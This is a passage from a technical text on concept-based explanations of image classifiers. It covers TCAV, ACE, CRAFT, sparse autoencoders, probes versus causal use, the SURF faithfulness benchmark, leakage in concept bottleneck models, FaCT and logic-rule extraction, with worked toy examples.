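Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This check eliminated some high scores for "dotted" on zebras. It can't correct for poorly chosen examples, because the vector captures whatever the examples share. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

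Suppose the toy wolf classifier's activations are the three concept scores and each concept vector points along its own score. The sensitivities of the head's sum are then the gradients from the previous section, 2, 1 and 1, so all three concepts get a TCAV score of 1 and snow ranks no higher than the other two.

### The captioned photographs

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a setting where they could work out the right answer. They added a one-word caption to the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set, the caption always named the class. In three others, they replaced it with a random word at a fixed rate. A network trained on one of these sets could rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and measured accuracy again, since a network that relied on the captions would do badly without them.

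For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the balance between the two changed with the rate of wrong captions. The TCAV scores followed the accuracy results in both cases.

Saliency maps did much worse. The researchers showed maps from two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers correctly identified which of these mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

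The result helped make the case for concepts in 2017, but the comparison favoured TCAV. The researchers had fitted vectors to the two candidates that mattered, and they compared the TCAV scores with the answer themselves instead of asking the workers to interpret them. The maps came from only two attribution methods.

### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a program that finds concepts automatically. ACE cuts about 50 images of one class into segments of three sizes, runs each segment through the network and clusters segments with similar activations. After dropping outliers, it treats each cluster as a concept and computes a TCAV score for it.

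ACE found that the lettering on a police van mattered to a widely used image classifier, but the asphalt under it didn't. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 basketball training images the researchers checked, 48 contained a jersey. ACE outputs each concept as an unnamed cluster, and people agree only moderately well on what to call it. When 30 participants each described ACE's clusters in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

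Clustering puts every segment into exactly one concept. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used matrix factorisation instead, which lets one piece of an image contain several. They cut the images into crops and write the activations of each crop as one row of a matrix A. The program then looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, with no negative entries, that minimise

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

where the double bars and the square stand for the sum of all squared differences. The columns of W are the concept vectors, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Because no entry is negative, concepts can add to each other but never cancel. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain most of it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where its parts may still be separate.

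To measure importance, CRAFT randomly scales the concept amounts, rebuilds the activations from them and runs the head. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output that involves the concept, alone or together with others. CRAFT can also draw a heat map for each concept. In the paper's opening example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced this to two concepts that the researchers read as "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in pictures of people shovelling.

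A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to copy the activations of a layer through a list of units, only a few of which may be active at once. In the form that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives, with a for the activations,

z = σ(Mᵀ(a − b₀) + b) and â = Dz + b₀

Training adjusts the matrices M and D and the offsets b and b₀ so that the copy â is close to a. The function σ leaves most entries of z at zero. The columns of D are the concept vectors, and the entries of z are the amounts of each. One autoencoder can cover every class, whereas ACE and CRAFT handle one class at a time.

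*Archetypal SAE* (2025) treats clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders as versions of the problem of approximating the activations with combinations of directions from a list. Many lists may do this about equally well, so two engineers who run the same software on the same network could report different concepts. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that separate training runs of a standard sparse autoencoder are likely to give different lists, and they propose changes that make the lists more stable.

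### What concepts add to a heat map

A heat map shows where in one image the network responded, and the image pieces that best match a concept vector help a person guess what it responded to there. Because the same vector applies to every image, ACE could link "basketball" with jerseys in general. With heat maps alone, a developer would have to compare them one by one to find that link.

Like feature scores, a list of weighted concepts doesn't show how the concepts combine. It also leaves out how they relate to each other in the image. As Lee and colleagues note in their review of concept methods, finding "fluffy" and "ear" doesn't imply a fluffy ear. How much this matters varies by class. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted pieces of each class's four top concepts at random onto a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, so the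 arrangement of the pieces can't have mattered much for those classes. It did far worse on other classes, which suggests that it needed the arrangement or something that wasn't among the four concepts.

Researchers have also joined concept vectors to heat maps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) did this for concepts that a user supplies. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automated the choice of concepts as well. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program looks for them in the images. ConEx keeps an attribute if it turns up in at least 15% of the class's images and passes a test of how well the concepts cover the object. The concept vector is a difference of two averages:

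v = (mean activation of segments with the concept) − (mean activation of segments with other concepts)

To locate the concept in a new image, ConEx reduces v to one weight per channel and takes the weighted sum of the channel grids, as Grad-CAM does with class weights. It then multiplies the result by an ordinary attribution map for the class, so a spot is highlighted only if the concept is present there and the spot matters to the output. ConEx weights each concept's map by how far the class probability falls when the concept's region is blanked out, and adds the maps together.

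ConEx came first in the paper's tests of heat maps, by small margins. In one test, it scored 0.64 for correctness on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove cleanly, while the next-best method scored 0.61. In a study of 58 people, participants shown a highlighted concept picked the matching explanation from five options 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE. ConEx's heat maps work only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it supplies concept vectors but can't yet show where in the image they apply.

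A more serious problem is how ConEx picks its vocabulary. The language model lists what a wolf looks like, and the coverage test favours concepts that lie on the animal, so snow in the background could easily fail both steps. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts that make sense to people may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. But if the network relies on snow, a faithful explanation has to include it.

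### Decodable and used

A probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. If the probe is accurate, the concept can be decoded from the activations, but the network doesn't necessarily use it to reach its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only for generating hypotheses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as evidence of correlation.

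Suppose the toy classifier had a fourth activation that is 1 when a photograph carries a camera timestamp, and the head gave it a weight of zero. A probe would detect timestamps perfectly, although they never affect the output. TCAV should be safer because it takes the gradient of the output, but it depends on where the concept vector points. Let snow appear in 80% of the timestamped photographs and 40% of the others, with no difference in trees or ears. The difference of averages, in the order snow, trees, ears, timestamp, is then

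v = (0.4, 0, 0, 1)

and the sensitivity of the head's sum is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 on every photograph. The timestamp gets a perfect TCAV score for "wolf" because snow has leaked into its vector.

The same thing happened with a real skin-cancer classifier. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images without any microscope artefact, so it couldn't have learned to treat one as a sign of melanoma. They then pasted a microscope lens into some of the test images, more often into those showing melanoma. A linear probe still assigned the lens more importance as its correlation with melanoma in the test images rose, up to 12% of the total. Two kinds of concept vector also gave the lens high scores.

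The researchers' own method, ICON, considers all the concepts and the true class together and measures how much of the variation in a layer each one explains. It correctly found the lens in the early layers, since the lens is visible in the image, but attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to it. In networks trained to use the lens as a shortcut, the lens's share at the output rose as high as 43%. Following a concept through the layers shows whether it fades out or reaches the decision, though ICON only measures variation and doesn't change anything inside the network.

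Changing the activations tests more directly whether a network uses a concept. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activations of image patches that contained objects. Yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the output. In the middle layers, where the probe did poorly, the same swap did change the output. A probe can therefore miss information that a network uses, as well as find information it doesn't use.

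Language models show a milder version of this gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that distinguishes true from false using a model's activations and broke it down into directions from a sparse autoencoder. They removed sets of these directions and counted how often the model's true-or-false answer flipped. Removing directions that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing those that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

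### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Even if every listed concept is in use, the list may not account for the output. Kumar and Ahuja designed a measure called SURF, for "surrogate faithfulness", to check this for methods that find concepts automatically. Their surrogate is meant to do what a reader would do with the explanation, which is to multiply the amount of each concept by its importance and add up the results:

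ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢₖ is the amount of concept k for class i in the network's final activations, αᵢₖ is the concept's importance for that class, and ŷᵢ is the predicted score. Many networks also compute their real class scores as a weighted sum at the last layer, so the surrogate is no more complicated than the step it has to reproduce.

Earlier measures relied more on computation outside the explanation. The measure introduced with ICE, a factorisation method that preceded CRAFT, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the network's own head, which applies all its weights, though the reader of the explanation sees none of them. The measure for another method, ConceptSHAP, trains another small network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the activations. Neither measure uses the importances, so an explanation could display any importances without lowering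 its score.

SURF compares the surrogate with the network on all classes, both in the raw scores and in the probabilities. The probability error is

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if the two put all their probability on different classes. Looking only at the top class can hide large errors. If a network's raw scores for two classes are 3 and 0 and the surrogate's are 0.3 and 0, both choose the first class. But the network gives it a probability of 95% and the surrogate 57%, a probability error of 0.38.

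Kumar and Ahuja then tested the measures with a method similar to the randomisation checks for saliency maps. They built a perfect explanation by using the last layer's weights as the concept vectors, one for each class, and each vector's length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the vectors too. A sound measure should give a larger error for the random versions.

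| Explanation | Probability error with SURF's surrogate | With ICE's | With ConceptSHAP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and vectors | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Random importances had no effect on ICE's surrogate, and ConceptSHAP's surrogate did far better on pure noise than on the perfect explanation. SURF's zero in the first row is expected, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate. That explanation would also be useless to a person, because it explains "chair" with a single direction that means "chair". A good SURF score therefore needs to be accompanied by evidence that the concepts make sense.

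For the benchmark, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained to tell apart 101 kinds of object. Each method could use five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class as the network | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | Vectors trained to preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 0.882 |
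| CRAFT | Factorisation, class by class | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | Factorisation, class by class | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | Several directions per concept | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, from segmented images | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | One list for all classes | 99.2% | 0.195 |

CRAFT's surrogate matched the network's top class 90.6% of the time, but its probability error of 0.878 was almost the same as that of a random explanation. This can happen if the surrogate gives that class only slightly more probability than each of the others. With 101 classes, if the network gives its top class a probability of 0.89 and the surrogate gives every class about 0.01, their probabilities for the top class differ by about 0.88.

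Some of the error for CRAFT may therefore come from SURF using CRAFT's importances as multipliers in a sum. These importances are shares of variation, which can't be negative and weren't designed for this use. Kumar and Ahuja computed MCD's importances from the last layer's weights, which suits the surrogate, so the ranking is less fair than the table suggests. But if readers can't combine CRAFT's amounts and importances into a prediction, the explanation must include another way to use them.

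Kumar and Ahuja attribute the errors partly to fitting concepts one class at a time. CRAFT fits the concepts for "chair" only on images the network classifies as chairs, but the surrogate must then use those concepts to give a picture of a lamp a low chair score. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it learns from all the images together. It also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, with 0.226 on InceptionV3 and 0.567 on VGG11, where it matched the top class only 62% of the time. In a test on predicting people's ages from photographs, its surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average. The network's own error against the true ages was 5.14 years, so the explanation missed a good deal of the network's behavior. With more concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then leveled off, while CRAFT and ICE improved little and sometimes got worse.

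All of these results are about the final layer, where the surrogate works because the class scores are just a weighted sum of the activations. The path from a middle layer to the output is non-linear, and Kumar and Ahuja leave that case to future work. Even a perfect SURF score would therefore cover only the last and simplest step of the network.

### Deleting concepts, and training for faithfulness

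Most papers that propose a concept-finding method use the deletion test from the previous section, removing concepts instead of pixels. In CRAFT's version, the researchers set a concept's amount to zero, rebuild the activations and run the head on them.

Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections to deleting a concept from a network's activations. First, it's unclear how to do it, because setting the concept's amount to zero may leave traces of it or disturb other concepts. Second, the altered activations, like images with holes, may be unlike anything the network normally processes. They cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature.

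Even a clean deletion can mislead. The toy classifier labels a photograph with snow, trees and pointed ears as a wolf, with a sum of 4. Deleting either the trees or the ears leaves 3, which doesn't change the output. Deleting one concept at a time would therefore suggest that both are irrelevant, although the wolf label requires at least one of them. Deletion also tests only the order of the importances, so an explanation that ranks the concepts correctly would get a perfect score even if its numbers were far off.

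Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, tried to build faithfulness into the search for concepts. They found that factorisation can copy the activations well and still lose what the head needs. Taking images of trains that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly every time, they rebuilt the activations from CRAFT's concepts, and the head now gave the right class for only 40% of them. FACE therefore adds a second term to CRAFT's objective:

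½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(f(A) ‖ f(UWᵀ))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the class probabilities from the rebuilt activations differ from the original ones, and λ sets its weight. With the extra term, the head classified all the rebuilt train images correctly. The average divergence fell from 0.110 with CRAFT to 0.021 on a face dataset with four classes, but only from 0.240 to 0.220 on ImageNet, which has a thousand. The paper gives a mathematical guarantee that a small divergence keeps the probabilities close, but at 0.220 it still allows an average probability error of up to 0.33.

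However, Bhusal and colleagues mainly rely on inserting and deleting the concepts to show that they are faithful. On deletion for ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891 and CRAFT scored 0.752, and Kumar and Ahuja's objections apply to both scores. The divergences are better evidence because they compare outputs without removing any concept. But like ICE's measure, they use the network's own head and ignore the importances shown to the user. Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark doesn't include FACE, so it remains open whether a reader could work out the network's output from FACE's concepts.

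The choice of test matters because the methods give different accounts of what a network relies on. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was the hair, while FACE's was the features of the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. One could test this by changing the hair colour in the photographs, but not the faces, and running the network again.

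## Models that must decide through named concepts

Researchers who find concepts in a trained network still have to show that the network uses them. A concept bottleneck model is meant to avoid this problem because its designers choose the concepts first, and its head, the part that makes the final decision, receives only the concept scores. Designers can convert an ordinary network by shrinking one layer to one activation per concept and training each activation to be that concept's score.

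### Training the model and correcting a concept

Each training example has an input x, concept labels c and a correct answer y. A concept loss L_C measures how far the scores are from the labels, and a task loss L_Y measures how far the decision is from the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compared three ways of using them to train the encoder g and the head f:

independent: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

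sequential: g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

joint: g and f together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

In independent training, the head learns from the true concepts, but in use it receives the encoder's scores. In sequential training, the head learns from the encoder's scores, including their mistakes. Joint training also adjusts the encoder's scores to improve the head's predictions, and λ sets the penalty for scores that differ from the concept labels.

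The researchers tried all three on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The X-rays were graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The photographs covered 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
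| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points. It also lets users correct the model's concept scores. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can overwrite that score, and the head then recomputes the grade. When the researchers simulated this with the recorded labels, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since its head was trained on true values. But a joint model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts.

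### The argument for faithfulness by construction

That failure is awkward for the usual case for these models, which runs as follows:

1. The decision depends on the input only through the concept scores.
2. Each score means the concept it is named after.
3. Therefore the concepts explain the decision.

The architecture guarantees that the model decides only through its named concepts, as long as the designers add no side path around the bottleneck. To understand the decision, people must also be able to follow the head, the part of the model that turns concepts into a decision. The X-ray model's head was a small neural network, so a radiologist could see the ten concepts but not how the model combined them. A weighted sum or a layer of logic rules would make that visible.

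No architecture guarantees that each score represents its concept, a property called grounding. The bird models got only about 3% of their concept predictions wrong, but high concept accuracy is incomplete evidence of grounding. It measures only whether a score falls on the correct side of a threshold, while the head receives the exact score.

### A snow score that contains the answer

Suppose a bottleneck model must tell wolves from huskies using only the concept "snow". The four kinds of photograph below are equally common.

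| Photograph | True value of "snow" | Snow score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Husky on snow | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Wolf without snow | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Husky without snow | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose an encoder's score for "snow" is 0.9 for wolves on snow, 0.6 for huskies on snow, 0.4 for wolves elsewhere and 0.1 for huskies elsewhere. Every score rounds to the correct value, so concept accuracy is 100%. Snow itself doesn't help distinguish wolves from huskies, since half the animals on snow are wolves and so are half the others. Yet a head that outputs "wolf" for 0.9 and 0.4 and "husky" for 0.6 and 0.1 is always right. The explanation shown to the user is "snow", but the head is using other information about the animal that the encoder put in the score. This use of information beyond the named concept is called leakage.

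Leakage can also make a true correction produce a wrong answer. If a user confirms that the husky is standing on snow and raises the snow score from 0.6 to 1, a head that treats scores above 0.75 as wolves on snow will now classify the husky as a wolf.

Joint training can favor leaky scores. With the usual logarithmic loss, the four scores have an average concept loss of 0.31, whereas perfect scores of 0 and 1 would have none. But the head can do no better than chance with perfect scores, which gives a task loss of 0.69, while the leaky scores allow a task loss close to zero. The leaky scores therefore give a lower total loss whenever λ is below about 2.25. Leakage is still possible with a larger λ, because an encoder could distinguish the two animals with scores of 0.99 and 0.999, which would add far less concept loss.

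### The experiments that revealed leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained X-ray models with a single concept each. For comparison, they gave a head the true value of that concept. Its error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. To do that much better, the joint models' concept scores must have contained information beyond the concept itself. Independent and sequential models had errors close to the head's, which suggests that joint training introduced the extra information.

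Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential models leak too. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two scores. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected if the scores carried no information about the digit. The encoder had never been trained on the odd-or-even task, but its scores varied with how far each image lay from the boundary of "4" or "5", and that distance gives some information about which digit the image shows.

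Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another of their tests, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of the numbers. The score was the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The two true labels allow at most 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third number in its scores for the other two.

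Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. Given the weaknesses of saliency maps, this only hints that the encoder doesn't rely on the relevant body parts. But the bird dataset gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so an encoder could predict leg colour correctly from the species, without using the part of the image that shows the legs.

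### Measuring leakage

The most widely applicable measures come from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and score ĉᵢ, their concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity contains about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to specify the answer. In the snow example, H(y) is 1 bit. The score gives all of that bit and the true value of "snow" gives none of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A related measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information two scores contain about each other with how much the two true concepts contain about each other.

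Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced every concept score with the true concept, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, and the other did 30 percentage points worse. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of drop in performance ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

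*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the picture or its class, and retraining the model. A model that decides through the meaning of its concepts should then be able only to guess. The paper's own model passed. A "label-free" bottleneck model, which gets its concepts from other AI models instead of human annotators, leaked strongly because its head predicts the class from continuous activations.

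However, a low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and an energy-based model had by far the lowest concepts-task leakage, at 0.002 against 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't have to carry extra information about the answer.

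### Hard concepts, penalties and longer lists

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. In the snow example, this removes the leak and cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, the best possible from "snow" alone. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found the same effect on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50% with rounding. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models trained independently with hard concepts.

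Rounding discards uncertainty, because 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1. It also doesn't guarantee grounding, since the "red light" symbol still switched on for pedestrians. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, can together encode a lot of information about an image.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps continuous scores but penalises any information in them that the concept doesn't account for. Standard training requires a score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information, in principle even the entire image. The extra loss term is, in effect, the squared distance between the encoder's output and a fixed target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the snow example, this would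 pull the wolf's and husky's scores towards the same number.

The fixed targets also determine what value to use when correcting a concept. Many bottleneck models pass the head an unbounded score, which another function converts to a probability. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so in the original bird experiments, the researchers instead replaced a score with its 5th or 95th percentile in the training data. This workaround has no clear meaning if the score also encodes information besides the concept.

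Neither remedy helps when the concepts leave out something the task needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so a model trained to be accurate may encode that information in the tumour grade score. A longer list of concepts can cover more of what the task needs, but somebody has to think of the concepts and label them. It also gives the encoder more scores in which to encode extra information. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments with random concepts, leakage increased with the number of concepts.

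### Letting the extra information through

Some designers accept that their list is incomplete and give the head more to work with. A concept embedding model replaces each score with a vector. For concept i the encoder produces a probability pᵢ and two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the head receives

pᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ⁻

A user corrects the concept by setting pᵢ to 1 or 0. These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks, and they usually improve when users correct them, partly because they are trained with random corrections. But the encoder computes both vectors separately for each photograph. It can produce one "snow present" vector for wolves and another for huskies, and setting pᵢ to 1 doesn't remove that difference, so improvement after corrections is not evidence against leakage in these models. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the extra information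 is the main source of the models' accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this is often the right trade-off. He trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model, trained independently to limit leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. Another, with 500 unnamed activations alongside the concepts, identified 73.3% with almost the same concept accuracy. Its training included an intervention loss, the task loss after every concept is set to its true value, and it responded well to corrections.

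He also compared the two models' heads. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species, about as many as two models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the intervention loss, the overlap fell to 2.0. He infers from this that the leaky model uses the concepts much as the other one does, and asks why anyone should call it less interpretable.

The five largest weights can be the same while hundreds of smaller ones decide the outcome. The leaky model with only some concepts corrected beat the independent model with all 22 corrected, so it must have been using information that the concepts don't contain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without leakage can't offer a fuller one. That is a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful, because the decision doesn't depend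 on the concepts alone. The user also can't tell from the concept list which birds the model identified by other means. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the task on similar grounds but rejects leakage between concepts in every case.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the extra activations hold the task information that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept is in the part that a correction overwrites. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting these conditions and a correction can still make its predictions worse by any amount. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the effect of a correction also depends on the head. A correction changes the concept score but not the unnamed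 activations, and the head may never have been trained on that combination.

The danger is greatest when a user corrects only a few concepts, as most users would. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss alone, the models ended up slightly better once all 50 were correct. But on 91.2% of the paths there was some point at which the average loss was higher than before any correction. The researchers then added a penalty for each training step at which one more correction increases the loss:

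max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This lowered the share of harmful paths to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The average worst increase in loss, already small, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. These are averages over many photographs, so a user correcting the model on a single photograph could still do more harm than good.

### Exact sums from pixels to decision

In *FaCT* (2025), Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts instead of choosing them in advance. They insert it into an image network and make the later layers work only from its reconstruction of the activations, so the network bases every decision on those concepts. The design also makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each concept adds to a class score and how much each pixel adds to a concept.

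The network consists of B-cos layers, which have no constant terms. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, a unit in such a layer outputs

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where cos(w, x) measures how well the two vectors line up and B is a fixed number. Take w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (4, 3) and B = 2. Then w · x is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. One can also multiply the weights by 0.96 first, which gives 0.576 and 0.768. The two inputs then contribute 0.576 × 4 and 0.768 × 3, or 2.304 each, and these add up to the output exactly. Because every layer works this way, the whole chain reduces to a single set of weights for the given image, and

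class score = sum of concept contributions

concept activation = sum of pixel contributions

In the paper's example of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the class score.

Even though the contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't predict how the output would change without a concept, because the weights depend on the input. If the second input in the example drops from 3 to 0, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output to 1.44, a loss of 3.168 rather than the 2.304 that the input contributed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test. Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered the class score faster than removing them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices. The test also revealed a few concepts that were active in every image and whose removal sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect that these represent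 an average image. They contribute to every decision and would be uninformative to a user.

FaCT lost less than 3% in accuracy on ImageNet compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. To measure whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images, the researchers used a separate image network, DINOv2, to compare the regions that activated the concept. They subtracted the score of a random concept, so 0 means no better than chance. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, and the network's individual channels scored 0.09.

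In a study with 38 volunteers, participants saw the ten images that activated a concept most and rated its interpretability on a five-point scale. They rated FaCT's concepts well above individual channels. Heat maps showing which pixels activated the concept raised the ratings for early layers by about half a point on average. The paper plots this comparison for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, but concepts picked for their low ratings tend to score higher with a new group of raters even without the maps. The ratings measure whether people thought they saw a common theme, not whether they identified the right one.

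### Naming a traced concept

FaCT's concepts come without names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of basketball players that the network classified as volleyball. They interpreted four concepts that contributed to both classes as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. They then used a program to match each concept to the common English word with the most similar pattern of activation in CLIP, a network that links images and text. Even after the researchers picked the best of three suggestions, the shirt concept was labelled "rugby" and the limbs concept "flexible".

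Exact tracing can't show which name is right, because the contributions are the same under either name. Consistency can't show it either, because a concept that always responds to bare arms and one that always responds to athletic poses could activate on the same ten photographs. To choose between "limbs" and "flexible", someone would have to test the concept on pictures that show one without the other, such as people standing stiffly in short sleeves. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may use concepts nobody can interpret. A plausible but wrong name is harder to notice than an uninterpretable concept, because the contributions still add up correctly.

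## Logic formulas extracted from a network's behaviour

A logic formula can show how concepts combine in a decision, which FaCT's sums don't. Researchers have extracted formulas from neural networks since the early 1990s. Some early methods used the weights to find combinations of inputs that switch a neuron on, then rewrote the results layer by layer. Geng, Xu and colleagues note in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) that this search grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it was practical only for very small networks. Other methods ignored the weights. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), queries a network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Each path through the tree is an "and" of conditions, so the tree amounts to an "or" of "and"s. Craven and Shavlik reported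 that the trees were highly faithful to the networks.

In his doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) treated this kind of extraction as inductive learning, which here means inferring a general rule from examples labelled with the network's outputs. Fidelity measures how well the rule matches the network's outputs on further cases. *NeuroRule* (2026) still works this way. It evolves sets of rules to imitate a network, favours short ones, and samples the network for new examples when the original training data is unavailable.

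### From concept scores to a formula

Ciravegna and colleagues applied the idea to concepts. A Logic Explained Network is a neural network whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1, and each input must be a concept that people can understand. Such a network can be the head of a concept bottleneck model, classify a table of data directly, or imitate another classifier. After training, a program extracts a formula for each class:

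1. It runs the available cases through the network and rounds every concept score and every output to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.
2. It discards the concepts that matter little to the class.
3. It stacks the cases into a table, with one column for each remaining concept and one for the output.
4. It turns each row with output 1 into an "and" and joins these with "or".
5. It simplifies the result.

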